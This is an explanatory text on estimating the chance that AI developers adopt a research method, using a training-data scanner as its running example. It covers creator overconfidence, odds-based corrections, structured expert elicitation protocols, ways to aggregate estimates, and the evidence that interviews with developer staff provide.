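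These results fit the idea that people overrate demand for their own work, but people can also persist without overrating their chances. An inventor who accepts a 4% chance of success might still spend another $1,000 if success would bring in more than $25,000, or might simply enjoy the work. *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship*, by Astebro, Herz and colleagues, reviews several explanations for why entrepreneurs carry on despite low returns. Most of these inventors had little reason to hope for a large profit, since the median return on ideas that reached the market despite a grade of D was a loss of 28.5%. Still, a team that keeps promoting a method after three developers have turned it down may know that its chances are poor, so anyone who wants the team's probability estimate has to ask for it.

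Berg (2016), in *Balancing on the Creative High-Wire*, compared people's forecasts of the success of their own ideas and of others' ideas. According to Lee's (2016) article for Stanford's business school, Berg had 339 circus professionals each watch ten videos of circus acts and predict how much audiences would like, share and financially support them, then showed the acts to more than 13,000 people. The professionals who created acts overestimated how well their own would do, but they judged one another's acts more accurately than circus managers did. Managers tended to undervalue unusual acts and, according to Government Executive's *The Best Judge of An Employee's Ideas Isn’t a Boss, but Coworkers* (2016), did no better than people with no circus background.

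Berg's comparison helps separate two of the four explanations. The creators understood audiences well enough to judge other people's acts, so their errors about their own acts more likely came from an inflated view of their work than from a general misreading of demand. The result about managers is harder to apply to AI developers. The circus managers were predicting what an audience would enjoy, whereas a manager at developer A would be predicting a decision that she may make herself, and she knows her budget, which the researchers who built the scanner don't.

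For policy, the city trials are only loosely comparable to researchers judging interest in their own work, because the nudge-unit staff who overestimated adoption were forecasting it for trials in general, not just their own.

### Whether to discount an author's figure

Reviewers, buyers and audiences have all been less enthusiastic about people's work than its creators expected or hoped. A funder who accepts every applicant's estimate will therefore expect too many adoptions and tend to support the most optimistic applicants. Unless the lead author can show that she is an exception, the funder has reason to lower her 50% estimate too.

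One objection is that acceptance by reviewers isn't adoption. Reviewers have to reach a decision, and accepting a paper requires little of them. A developer can ignore a paper entirely and has to spend time and money to use its method. This difference could make authors more or less overoptimistic about adoption than about acceptance. They get much less feedback about adoption, which probably makes their estimates of it less accurate. But a researcher who has watched developers ignore three of her methods may be less optimistic about the fourth than about her next conference paper. The NeurIPS survey is therefore a good reason to distrust an author's estimate of adoption, but it doesn't tell us much about how large the error is.

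Authors also know things that outsiders don't. An engineer may have told the lead author that developer A will rebuild its data filters next spring, which would be an unusually good time to add a scanner. If the funder discounts her estimate to correct for optimism, it also discounts this fact, so it's better to ask her for the fact and treat it as evidence. Moving from the base rate of 15% to her estimate of 50% means raising the odds from 0.18 to 1, which takes a likelihood ratio of 5.7. A request for the code had a likelihood ratio of only 2. If she can point to facts with a combined ratio of nearly six, the team should accept her 50%. If the request is all she has, the evidence supports only 26%.

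### A correction in odds

When an author can't or won't explain a figure, the NeurIPS results provide a rough correction. The median forecast of 70% has odds of 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33. An acceptance rate of about 25% has odds of 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33, which is one seventh as much. The correction is therefore

corrected odds = stated odds × 1/7

The lead author's estimate of 50% equals odds of 1, so the corrected odds are 1/7, or a probability of 12.5%. The same correction turns 20% into 3%, 70% into 25% and 90% into 56%. Working in odds keeps every corrected estimate between 0% and 100%, and still allows a very confident author's estimate to exceed 50% after correction.

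The result of 12.5% is close to the scanner's base rate, but this doesn't confirm either figure. The factor comes from the median author's error about one kind of event, and here it corrects one person's forecast of another kind. The nudge-unit staff's overestimate (37% against a real 27%) implies a much smaller correction, a factor of about 0.63, which would turn 50% into 39%. Nobody knows which factor is closer to the right one for AI developers.

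The correction doesn't fit the NeurIPS forecasts very well except near their median. Most of the forecasts were above 35%, and in that range papers were accepted at the same rate whatever probability their authors gave. That rate must have been roughly a quarter, but the correction gives 12.5% for a forecast of 50% and 56% for a forecast of 90%.

The formula is also unfair to authors whose estimates were right. A NeurIPS author who said 30% was probably about right, but the formula would cut her figure to 6%. If a careful researcher gives her method a 15% chance of adoption, a funder who applies the formula will enter 2.5%. If she knows about the discount, she'll have to say 55% for the funder to arrive at 15%. A funder who announces a fixed discount therefore encourages the exaggeration the discount was meant to remove. The formula is more useful for privately deciding when to question an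 author about her estimate than for calculating expected benefit.

### Remedies

Outsiders are less attached to the work and usually have nothing to gain from its funding. The Canadian analysts sorted inventions well, since 30% of the 148 ideas they didn't advise inventors to drop reached the market, compared with 4% of the rest. But they were also too optimistic. They gave grades rather than probabilities, and when Åstebro and Koehler used a statistical model to convert their judgements into probabilities, the results were consistently higher than the real success rates. The analysts had focused on the merits of each idea and made too little allowance for how rarely any idea succeeds. Their senior colleague knew that success was rare and had guessed a rate below 10%. The NeurIPS authors had also seen the correct base rate, so telling forecasters the base rate may not be enough to prevent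 overestimates.

Åstebro and Koehler recommend linking each grade directly to a probability. At the Canadian centre, the success rates for grades B, C and D were 24%, 20% and 4% in the first period and 17%, 21% and 7% in 1994–2001. An inventor with a C could reasonably have estimated her chance of success at about 20%. The success rate for grade A is less reliable because so few ideas received it. In the first period 71% of 28 succeeded, and in the second neither of the two did.

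Berg's results suggest that the scanner team should choose not only managers but also outsiders who build other defences for training data. These outsiders should not be competing for the same grant. A successful record doesn't guarantee good judgement. According to Berg's abstract, reproduced in Baker Retailing Center's *Funded Phd Research*, creators lost their advantage over managers if their own poor ideas had previously succeeded in the market.

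Ranking one's own projects takes minutes and makes it impossible to inflate them all. A ranking doesn't give a probability, though, so the researcher still needs a base rate. Suppose the lead author has several methods with a base rate of 15%, and her ranking is as informative about adoption as the ICML rankings were about acceptance. At ICML, the odds of acceptance were 1.7 times as high for the highest-ranked papers as for the lowest-ranked. Spreading that ratio evenly around 15% gives about 19% for her favourite method and 12% for her least favourite. Her ranking could settle a close choice between two projects, but it could not justify an estimate of 50%.

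Rankings may become less honest once money depends on them. The ICML authors knew that their rankings would not affect decisions, and only 59% said they would be likely to give the same ranking if it did. In *Rejoinder*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discuss several ways to manipulate the rankings, such as favouring papers by students about to graduate, or placing a borderline paper above one that reviewers are sure to accept. They were then running an experiment at ICML 2026 in which the rankings did affect decisions. Similarly, a research group applying for a grant could rank first the project that most needs the money.

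An author who overrates developers' need for her work may learn more by naming the person who would have to act on it. "Developer A would want this" then becomes "the head of A's data team would assign an engineer to the scanner for two months and accept slower processing afterwards." If the lead author can't say who would make that decision or what they would have to postpone, she has little basis for estimating a 50% chance of adoption. If she can, the team can ask that person, although they may overstate their interest to be polite. There is less direct evidence for this remedy than for the others, but it takes almost no time and often reveals a missing step in the path to adoption.

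Comparing recorded forecasts with outcomes can correct all four kinds of error, because it measures the total gap whatever the cause. However, it is by far the slowest remedy, and it works only if the researcher follows up every project. The Canadian centre learned about its past clients mainly from newspaper clippings, so its analysts had an incomplete and biased picture of their own accuracy.

With enough outcomes, a researcher can replace the borrowed factor of 1/7 with her own. Suppose the lead author gave each of 20 earlier outputs a 40% chance of adoption, and developers adopted 3. Her stated odds were 0.67 and the real odds were 0.18, so her factor is about 1/4, which lowers her 50% estimate for the scanner to 21%. The factor would have been 1/6 with two adoptions and 3/8 with four, so 20 outcomes give only a rough correction, but it is based on her own forecasts of the right kind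 of event. If developers had adopted 8 of the 20, her factor would be 1 and her estimate would need no discount.

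## Structured expert elicitation

The scanner team has a base rate of 15% and its lead author's estimate of 50%, but other people know things that neither figure includes. A former manager at developer A may know how the company decides what to add to its data processing, and a lawyer may know that a regulator is about to ask about training data. The team could email five such people and ask each for the chance that A, B or C will use the scanner.

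The replies would be hard to interpret, because the five people might have different stages of adoption in mind. If they all replied in the same thread, later answers would probably drift towards the first answer or the most senior person's. The team could also decide afterwards whose answer to take seriously, and might find the optimists more convincing.

Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting and combining probabilities from several experts. Before seeing any answers, the team running it chooses the experts, the wording of the questions, the order of the steps and the formula for combining the answers. This makes better use of what the experts know and lets other people check or repeat the exercise, but it can't give the experts knowledge they lack.

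### The IDEA protocol

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) grew out of work for the Australian government on keeping out pests and diseases. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes how to run it.

Each panellist starts by studying the question and answering it alone. For the chance of a single event, the organisers ask for the lowest plausible probability, then the highest, then a best guess. Asking for the extremes first makes people consider how they might be wrong before they give a best guess.

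The organisers then show everyone all the answers and the reasons for them, under code names. Hemming and colleagues recommend holding back background data until this point, because people who see a number at the start tend to stay close to it. The scanner panel would therefore see the 15% base rate only after everyone had answered once.

Next the panellists talk, in a meeting or online. A facilitator picks out contrasting estimates and asks what could happen to make the high or the low one right. The panellists share evidence and clear up misreadings, but they don't have to agree. Everyone then gives a second estimate in private, so that nobody is embarrassed to change their mind or pressed to defend keeping their first estimate. Finally, the organisers combine the second estimates with a formula, usually a simple average.

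Suppose the scanner panel has five members, whose first estimates are 8%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 70%. In the discussion, the panel finds that the member who said 70% was counting trials as adoption. She rereads the question and changes her estimate to 35%. Two others make small changes after hearing about A's plans for its data filters, and the final estimates are 8%, 12%, 20%, 25% and 35%. The average falls from 28% to 20%, mostly because one member corrected her misreading.

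An expert panel estimated the density of coral-eating starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. All but one panellist estimated 0.5 starfish or fewer per survey tow, but the remaining estimate was so high that the average was 10.16. After a discussion, three panellists revised their answers and the average fell to 0.32, closer to the true figure of 0.14.

### Delphi, and whether discussion helps

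IDEA is a variant of the Delphi method. In Delphi, panellists answer a questionnaire over several rounds and never communicate directly. Between rounds, a facilitator shows them a summary of the group's answers. The original version continues until the panel reaches a consensus. Because panellists are anonymous, a famous or forceful one has less influence than in a meeting, but two who interpret a word differently may never find out. Hanea, Burgman and colleagues point out in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that a Delphi panel's answers can converge without becoming more accurate, and that improvement seems to depend on panellists seeing one another's reasons as well as their numbers.

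*Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) reports the fullest published test of IDEA. In it, 76 people were randomly divided into eight groups and given 14 questions about future conditions on the reef, including the starfish question. Of the 58 who completed both rounds, 44 changed at least one best guess after the discussion, and 36 of them became more accurate overall. In the second round, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three quarters of the individuals. The groups' ranges, which should have contained the truth 80% of the time, did so 69% of the time before discussion and 77% after it.

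Hanea and colleagues tested IDEA on yes-or-no events, which are more like adoption. Their forecasting tournament, funded by American intelligence, had 150 participants and 155 questions, such as whether Turkey would release an imprisoned Kurdish leader by a given date. Most participants had better Brier scores after the discussion than before it, and those who commented and shared material most had the best scores. But the study had no comparison group that answered twice without a discussion, so answering a second time might have been enough to improve the scores. The most active participants may also have been better forecasters to begin with.

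In the reef study, panellists could look up years of monitoring data, and the tournament's questions were about events in the news. Neither study was about decisions inside companies, where a panel on the scanner would have much less to investigate. The panel's discussion could clear up misreadings just as well but would probably add less evidence.

### Cooke's classical model

IDEA usually gives every panellist the same weight. The classical model, which Roger Cooke developed for technical risk studies, gives more weight to people who do well on test questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or will soon, but the panellists don't. For each question, panellists give a low figure, which they think the true value has a 5% chance of falling below; a middle figure, which they think it is equally likely to be above or below; and a high figure, which they think it has a 5%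 chance of exceeding.

These figures divide the possible answers into four zones, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over ten questions, a perfectly calibrated panellist should find about nine answers between her low and high figures and one outside them. The model compares the share of answers in each zone (*s*) with the share there should be (*p*), using

test statistic = 2 × number of questions × sum of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*)

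and converts the result into the probability that a well-calibrated person would do at least this badly by chance. This is her score for statistical accuracy. If her ten answers fall 1, 4, 4 and 1 across the zones, she scores 0.83. An overconfident colleague whose answers fall 3, 2, 2 and 3, so that six of the ten lie outside his ranges, scores 0.002.

The model also scores each panellist for information, with narrower ranges scoring higher, since anyone can be well calibrated by giving ranges too wide to be useful. A panellist's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. If the overconfident colleague has an information score of 2 and she has a score of 1, the products are 0.004 and 0.83, and he gets less than 1% of the total weight. The model also excludes anyone whose statistical accuracy falls below a cut-off, normally chosen to give the combined panel its best score on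 the test questions.

Accuracy scores as low as his are common. Colson and Cooke's *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* reports that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications of the model were statistically accurate. But the method needs careful preparation, and Hanea and Nane call it fairly demanding in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*.

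### The dispute over weights

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared weighted and equally weighted panels in 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015. When they scored both panels on the questions used to set the weights, the weighted panel scored better in 32 studies. That comparison favours weighting, so they also set the weights with 80% of the test questions and scored the panels on the other 20%. The weighted panel still scored better in 26 studies, a result that would have a probability of about 0.001 if weighting made no difference.

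Earlier checks had produced weaker results. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time, recalculated the weights and scored each panel on the omitted question. Weighted panels did better than unweighted ones in 9 of his 14 studies, which could be due to chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for weighting across 28 studies, but no significant advantage when they expanded the sample to 40.

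Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to weighting, and illustrates this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance, another gives it 20%, and the coin lands equally often on each side. The two experts deserve equal weight, so their combined forecast should be 50%. Removing one tails result gives the first expert four times the second's weight and raises the combined forecast for heads to 68%. The weighted panel then gives tails, the removed result, only a 32% chance. Removing a heads result causes the opposite error, so the check penalises the weighted panel every time.

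A more serious difficulty is that the choice between performance weighting and equal weighting depends on how much one values precision. On new questions, the performance-weighted panels in Colson and Cooke's study had statistical accuracy scores about three quarters of those of the equally weighted panels. They scored higher overall because the combined measure multiplies statistical accuracy by information, which reflects precision, and their information scores were twice as high. Someone mainly worried about overconfidence could therefore prefer equal weights. In 12 of the 33 studies, one common version of performance weighting scored the same as the best single expert, presumably because that person received all the weight.

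Other evidence for weighting is also mixed. Critics such as Bolger and Rowe argue that lasting differences in skill between experts are too hard to measure. When Hanea and colleagues applied Cooke's weights to their best group of forecasters, its Brier score improved only slightly, and chance could explain the difference. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) used data from 530 experts to test ways of producing a single best estimate of a quantity. Most of the benefit came from combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights, which improved the estimates by 46% compared with averaging the experts' median estimates. Adding performance weights raised the improvement to 65%.

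*Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) argues against simply averaging experts' single-number estimates, because a few experts are wrong by so much that adding more experts may not help. This matters for quantities such as the number of failures a method would prevent, where one guess can be a thousand times too high. Averaging probabilities is safer because they must lie between 0% and 100%.

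Equal weights are the better default for a panel on adoption. The organisers will rarely have enough good test questions to estimate weights, and giving all the weight to the best-calibrated panellist might exclude the judgement of the one person who knows how the developer makes decisions.

### Choosing the panel and the test questions

The scanner panel needs to know about the method, how the adopter makes decisions, the law and forecasting. Few people know about all four, so the team picks one person who builds other defences for training data, one former manager of data processing at a developer, one lawyer who works on AI regulation, and two forecasters with good records. The builder can estimate how much work the scanner would take to run, and the former manager knows who would have to approve it. The lawyer can say whether any rule due before the deadline might require it. The forecasters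 probably know least about scanners, but they are used to starting from base rates and turning vague impressions into numbers. The lead author can present her evidence and answer questions, but shouldn't give an estimate.

A panel of five keeps the arithmetic simple, but a real panel should be larger. Hemming and colleagues aim for 10 to 20 experts and cite evidence that accuracy improves little beyond 6 to 12.

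Seniority is a poor guide to who will estimate accurately. In the reef study, neither years of experience nor self-rated knowledge predicted accuracy, and the best performers were not people their peers had recommended. The clearest difference was between men and women. The ranges men gave with 80% confidence typically contained the true value 61% of the time, compared with 81% for women. Past performance on similar questions is the best guide, but organisers rarely have records of it, so they should look for a varied group of experts instead.

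Even if the team gives all panellists equal weight, test questions can show them how overconfident they are before they answer questions about the scanner. The best test questions are about past adoptions. The organisers could ask what percentage of new messages American cities kept using after a trial (12%), or what percentage of its White House commitments the average AI company had met (53%). Anyone who has read those studies would have to skip these questions, so it is better to use questions whose answers are unpublished. The team has already asked staff at A, B and C about 12 earlier methods for protecting training data. It could ask the panel how many of the 12 at least one developer had tried, how many months the typical trial lasted, and how many methods reached a released model. The developers would have to agree to this use of their answers.

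The team might also describe each of the 12 methods and ask for the probability that it reached a released model. Only one did, so someone who said 8% for every method would get an excellent Brier score of 0.08 without distinguishing that method from the others. Asking about trials as well would probably add more questions whose correct answer is yes and make the test better.

### Splitting adoption into steps

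Panellists may find several small steps easier to judge than one distant event. For developer A, a panellist might give an 80% chance that the data team notices the scanner, 25% that it then runs a trial, 60% that managers approve the scanner after a trial, and 85% that A ships a model trained on the scanned data after approval. Multiplying these gives about a 10% chance that the scanner is used on a released model, the same as in the earlier table of stages. The main obstacle is getting the data team to run a trial, so the research team could gain more by making a trial easier than by publicising the paper.

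Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose there is an even chance that A's managers are worried about planted documents. Each of the four steps has an 80% chance of success if they are worried and a 20% chance if they are not. A panellist who considers each step separately will give it 50%, and multiplying the four gives 6%. The real chance is the average of 0.8⁴ (41%) and 0.2⁴ (0.2%), which is about 21%.

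The panellist's estimate is too low because the steps are correlated. A developer that has run a trial probably worries about planted documents, so it is also more likely to approve the scanner. The correct probabilities for the four steps, each assuming the earlier steps succeeded, are 50%, 68%, 76% and 79%. The organisers should therefore ask, "If A has trialled the scanner, what is the chance that its managers approve it?" They should also give panellists time to think about what a trial would reveal about A.

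Adoption may also happen outside these steps. A contractor might scan the text before delivering it to A, or a new law might require A to use such a tool without a trial. If the usual route has a 10% chance of leading to adoption, and the other routes have a 4% chance when the usual one fails, the total probability of adoption is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.04, or about 14%.

Multiplying the probabilities of many steps can make almost any event look unlikely. If a panellist splits adoption into ten steps and gives each a cautious 90%, the product is 35%. It should be 74% if the right figure for each step is 97%. It's best to use only a few steps, ask separately for the probability of the whole event, and have panellists explain any large difference between the two answers.

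### Combining the scanner estimates

The panel's final estimates of 8%, 12%, 20%, 25% and 35% have a mean of 20% and a median (the middle value) of 20%. Another method is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which means multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root:

(0.087 × 0.136 × 0.250 × 0.333 × 0.538)^(1/5) = 0.221

Converting these odds back gives a probability of 0.221 / 1.221, or about 18%.

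The formula uses odds because taking the geometric mean of probabilities can give inconsistent results. If one person gives an event a 1% chance and another gives it 99%, the geometric mean of their probabilities is about 10%. The geometric mean of their probabilities that the event will not happen is also about 10%, although the two results should add up to 100%. Taking the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 50% in both cases.

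The three methods differ most when one panellist gives an extreme figure.

| Final estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12, 20, 25, 35% | 20% | 20% | 18% |
| 1, 12, 20, 25, 35% | 19% | 20% | 13% |
| 8, 12, 20, 25, 90% | 31% | 20% | 28% |

Extreme estimates have little effect on the median, which helps if they are mistakes but not if a lone dissenter knows something the others don't. A very high estimate among low ones raises the mean sharply, while the geometric mean of odds is more sensitive than the mean to a very low estimate. A single answer of 0% makes the geometric mean 0% whatever the other answers are, so a team that uses it cannot accept answers of 0% or 100%.

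The scanner team chose the geometric mean of odds in advance because it expects to update the forecast later. If new evidence doubles every panellist's odds, the combined odds double too, so the team can update the panel's figure without calling everyone back. The arithmetic mean of the probabilities doesn't have this property, though the difference here would be only about one percentage point. The team's working estimate is now 18%. The team also publishes the five individual estimates, which range from 8% to 35%, so that funders can see how much the panel disagreed.

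The 18% is close to the base rate of 15%, but the panellists had seen the base rate before they gave their final estimates, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. The team shouldn't average the two figures, because that would count the base rate twice.

### Panels on government action

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports a three-hour IDEA workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. To get 11 people with a good mix of experience, including former staff of the Department of Defense and the CIA, the organisers listed 82 candidates and invited 26. The panel estimated the probability that a government-led project will build the first AI system that could speed up research on AI algorithms tenfold, assuming that such a system first appears in the United States by the end of 2035. A project counted as government-led only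 if the government decided when to start and stop development and also acquired the finished model.

Each participant gave a median estimate and a range they were supposed to be 90% sure of. The medians averaged 34% overall, with forecasters averaging 28% and policy experts 40%. The average range ran from 11% to 61%.

The organisers also split the event, but into alternative forms of project instead of successive steps, so the probabilities are added, not multiplied. Participants gave 14% to a government-led consortium, 9% to a single contractor, 4% each to a government laboratory and to nationalisation, and 3% to legal compulsion of a company, for a total of 34%. For seven of the 11 participants, the sum matched their overall estimate exactly. For three others it differed by one percentage point, and for the last by eight. The match shows that participants were consistent, but not whether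 their estimates were accurate.

Participants' views changed only a little during the workshop. Eight of the 11 raised their estimates after seeing how often government projects had produced earlier technologies, but their first estimates still explained about 90% of the variation in their final ones. That figure would also be high if everyone had moved up by the same amount, so it mainly shows that participants who began with lower estimates than others also ended with lower ones. Discussion cleared up at least one misreading. Several participants had given invalid first answers to a question about military control because they had not noticed that it assumed a government-led project.

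Nobody can yet judge how good the 34% forecast is, and nobody ever will if no such system appears in the United States by 2035. The forecast is also about the role the government will play, not whether the government will use a particular piece of research. The exercise is more useful as an example of how to define an event carefully and report disagreement than as an estimate of adoption.

A question about restrictions on model releases is closer to the adoption of a policy proposal. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a series of surveys of AI experts, the general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, panellists forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release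 of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030. The experts' figures imply that if no government has done this by 2028, the chance that one does so by 2030 is about one in three (25 of the remaining 75 percentage points).

Those who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model and to powers under the EU's AI Act due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later one thought that companies' restraint would reduce the need for government action, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product instead of blocking its release.

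On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute decided that the order did not count as restricting a release, because the models were already out. A slightly broader question about restricting "access" to a model would probably have resolved as yes within days. Quoting the 50% as the chance that a major government will "restrict AI models" therefore describes a different event that may already have happened.

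### Finding informative early questions

The scanner team must wait two years for its answer, so it would help to find an earlier event that would change the forecast. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) developed a method for finding such events and tried it on the risk that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about which events would change their minds, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the chance of each event and how their view of the extinction risk would change depending on whether the event happened.

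McCaslin and colleagues rated each question by its value of information, which depends on how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their estimate. A question about a dramatic event has little value if the event almost certainly won't happen. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from forecasting platforms. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.025), but the ratings came from only eight people making quick judgements about very small probabilities. Popular questions also aren't usually written to inform estimates of extinction risk. The method takes a great deal of work, so the researchers suggest shorter interviews that yield only one or two questions each.

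The team can apply a simple version to its 18% estimate. Suppose the panel gives a 30% chance that A, B or C will run a trial within 12 months. If one does, the chance of use on a released model rises to 50%, and if none does, it falls to about 4%. The expected change in the estimate is 0.30 × 32 + 0.70 × 14, or about 19 percentage points. Suppose there is also a 2% chance that a government orders developers to scan their data in the same period, which would raise the chance of use to 90%. Without an order, the chance would fall only to about 16.5%, so the expected change is about 3 points.

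The team should therefore ask about a trial, since it would probably learn almost nothing from asking about a government order. But a trial is harder for the public to hear about than an order and could remain secret, so the team needs somebody at A, B or C who can tell it whether one has taken place.

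## Interviewing staff at AI developers

The scanner team needs someone at A, B or C to tell it about trials, and it could ask the same person whether her company will use the scanner. Staff know their employer better than an outside panel does, so their answers could be the best evidence the team can get. That depends on whether they know the company's plans, are free to discuss them, speak frankly, will still work there when the company decides, and have some influence over the decision.

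### What staff know and can say

Staff are more reliable about how their company works now, and about what happened to earlier methods, than about what it will do in 18 months. An engineer who runs A's data filters knows how long each filter takes and whether anybody has time to add another. She may not know next year's budget, or that her managers are considering buying filtered text from a contractor. Plans can also change well within two years. OpenAI stopped some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in the summer of 2026, which an engineer interviewed that spring could hardly have foreseen.

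Developers usually require their staff to keep information confidential, and they have a particular reason to hide a defence from attackers. The engineer who knows most about A's filters may be the least free to discuss them, so the team learns almost nothing about A's interest if she declines to answer. She can often say more about how her company makes decisions than about what it has decided. For example, she would reveal much less by explaining how the last new filter was approved than by saying which filters the company will add next year.

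Even staff who are free to talk may not be frank. An engineer who thinks a friendly researcher's method is useless has nothing to gain by saying so, and can easily praise it instead. Some staff also have reasons to mislead. An employee who wants A to take planted documents more seriously may say that it soon will, hoping that outsiders will hold the company to that. Former employees can speak more freely about the company's habits, but their knowledge goes out of date and some left on bad terms.

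Staff also leave. In the city trials, adoption was more common when someone who had worked on the trial was still in the department, though chance could explain the difference. The team should therefore ask each supporter of the scanner who would take it over if she left.

Interviewers' most common false assumption is probably that the interviewee has a say in the decision to adopt the output. Research teams mostly meet other researchers, through conferences and shared projects, and researchers rarely decide what goes into a company's data processing.

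### Four roles at a developer

At least four kinds of employee can affect whether A uses the scanner.

| Role | What this person can judge | Why the answer may mislead | A useful question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher who likes the method | Whether it works and improves on existing methods | She wouldn't have to run it or pay for it | "Have you tried it on any of your own data?" |
| Engineer who would maintain it | How much work it would take to install and run | She may exaggerate the work to avoid it | "What would you have to change first?" |
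| Product owner who bears its cost | How much delay or expense the model's schedule allows | He may never have heard of planted documents | "How many days of delay would you accept for this?" |
| Executive who approves it | Budget, legal duties and competing priorities | She may support safety in general without knowing what this method requires | "What was the last thing like this that you approved?" |

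Suppose the researcher gives a 60% chance that A will use the scanner, the engineer 20% and the product owner 5%. Averaging these figures would give the researcher's enthusiasm as much weight as the product owner's refusal to delay a release. It's better to ask each person about the step they know. The researcher can estimate the chance that the data team notices the paper, and the engineer the chance that the data team then runs a trial. The product owner and the executive can estimate the chance that the company accepts the scanner after a successful trial. Multiplying these answers, as the expert panel did, gives the chance that A will use the scanner, provided that each answer assumes the earlier steps have happened.

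One person may hold two of these roles at a small developer. At a large one, several product owners may have to approve, and any of them could refuse.

### What people say and what they do

A stated intention is what a person or organisation says it will do. Most measurements of the gap between stated intentions and actions come from studies of consumers and people trying to look after their health.

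In July 1964, the US Census Bureau asked households whether they intended to buy a car. A few days later, it asked many of the same households for the chance that they would. Juster (1966), in *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, compared both answers with the car purchases that about 400 of these households made over the next six months. Of the 26 that definitely or probably intended to buy within six months, half bought one. Of the 300 that did not intend to buy within a year, 11% bought one. Because this group was so large, it made 32 of the 67 purchases.

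The probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation in car purchases as the intentions did. Once Juster knew a household's probability, its stated intention no longer helped him predict whether it would buy. Much of the improvement came from the 300 households that stated no intention to buy. Of these, 180 gave a zero on the probability scale for the next six, 12 and 24 months, and only 4% of them bought a car, compared with 20% of the other 120. About a tenth of the sample answered "don't know" about their intentions, but all of them could give a probability.

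Juster suspected that some people, when asked about their plans, describe what they would like to do. Asking about chances makes it easier for them to admit that a wish may not come true, or that they might make an unplanned purchase. Similarly, an engineer at A may say that her team "isn't planning" to add a scanner when she thinks there is a 15% chance that it will.

The probabilities were still too low, averaging 12% when 17% of the households bought a car, even though strikes had made new cars scarce. Their advantage over stated intentions was less clear for refrigerators and other appliances. These results do not imply that engineers will underestimate adoption too, because the households were predicting their own spending and had no reason to please the interviewer.

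Morwitz's later review of 60 years of research on shoppers, *Consumers' Purchase Intentions and Their Behavior*, also concludes that intentions are useful but imperfect predictors of what people buy. *Sales Forecasts for Existing Consumer Products and Services* (Armstrong, Morwitz and Kumar, 2000) found that a simple average of several forecasts based on intentions had errors about a third smaller than extrapolations of past sales. Those products were already on the market, though, and buyers probably find it easier to predict whether they will buy a familiar product than a new one.

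The gap between intention and behaviour is also large in health. Prestwich et al. (2015) describe a review by Sheeran of studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening. In the median study, 47% of the people who intended to act didn't, while only 7% of those who intended not to act did so anyway. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) pooled 92 studies of exercise, covering 47,548 people, and found a correlation of 0.41 between intention and behaviour, so differences in intention account for about 17% of the variation in how much people exercise.

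The car survey and the health studies suggest that a "yes" is stronger evidence when few people give one, and a "no" is stronger evidence when many people say yes. Few households intend to buy a car in the next six months. Of the surveyed households that bought one, 19% had definitely or probably intended to, compared with 4% of those that didn't buy one, so a yes had a likelihood ratio of about 5. Having no intention of buying was weak evidence, with a ratio of 0.6. In the health studies, if half the people had intended to act, a yes would have a ratio of only 2.6 but a no would have a ratio below 0.2. If nearly every researcher at A calls the scanner interesting, the team should therefore pay more attention to the one who doesn't.

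An employee's stated intention probably predicts adoption less well than a consumer's predicts a purchase. A household can buy a car without anyone else's approval, whereas an engineer who intends to use the scanner still needs computing time, a manager's consent and a place in the release schedule. Companies' pledges, such as their White House commitments, may be firmer than their employees' intentions because they are public promises.

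### A follow-up with 97 AI researchers

There is one example of an interviewer who went back to AI researchers and asked what they had done. In February and March 2022, the interviewer spoke to 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each about the risks of advanced AI. The interviewer asked them some form of the question "Would you work on AI alignment?", meaning research on making AI systems do what their designers intend. Five to six months later, the interviewer followed up with 86 of them, and 82 replied. Of these, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15%, or about 12 people, said it led them to do something new at work. None of those who did something new had expressed interest in alignment work when interviewed.

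This result could easily arise by chance. If one interviewee in ten had expressed interest, and interest made no difference to later action, there would be a 28% chance that none of the 12 had expressed interest. The wording of the question also varied, and the interviewer suspected that people thought it was about whether they were free to take up a project close to their existing research. Someone without that freedom could say no and still read a paper or raise the subject with colleagues, and either might count as a new action.

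Neither sympathy for the arguments about risk nor expectations about when very capable AI would arrive predicted who would report a lasting effect or a new action. People who said during the interview that they had changed their minds were more likely to report a lasting effect on their beliefs later (a rank correlation of 0.49 among 50 people). However, this correlation concerns beliefs rather than practices, and the interviewees reported changes in both themselves.

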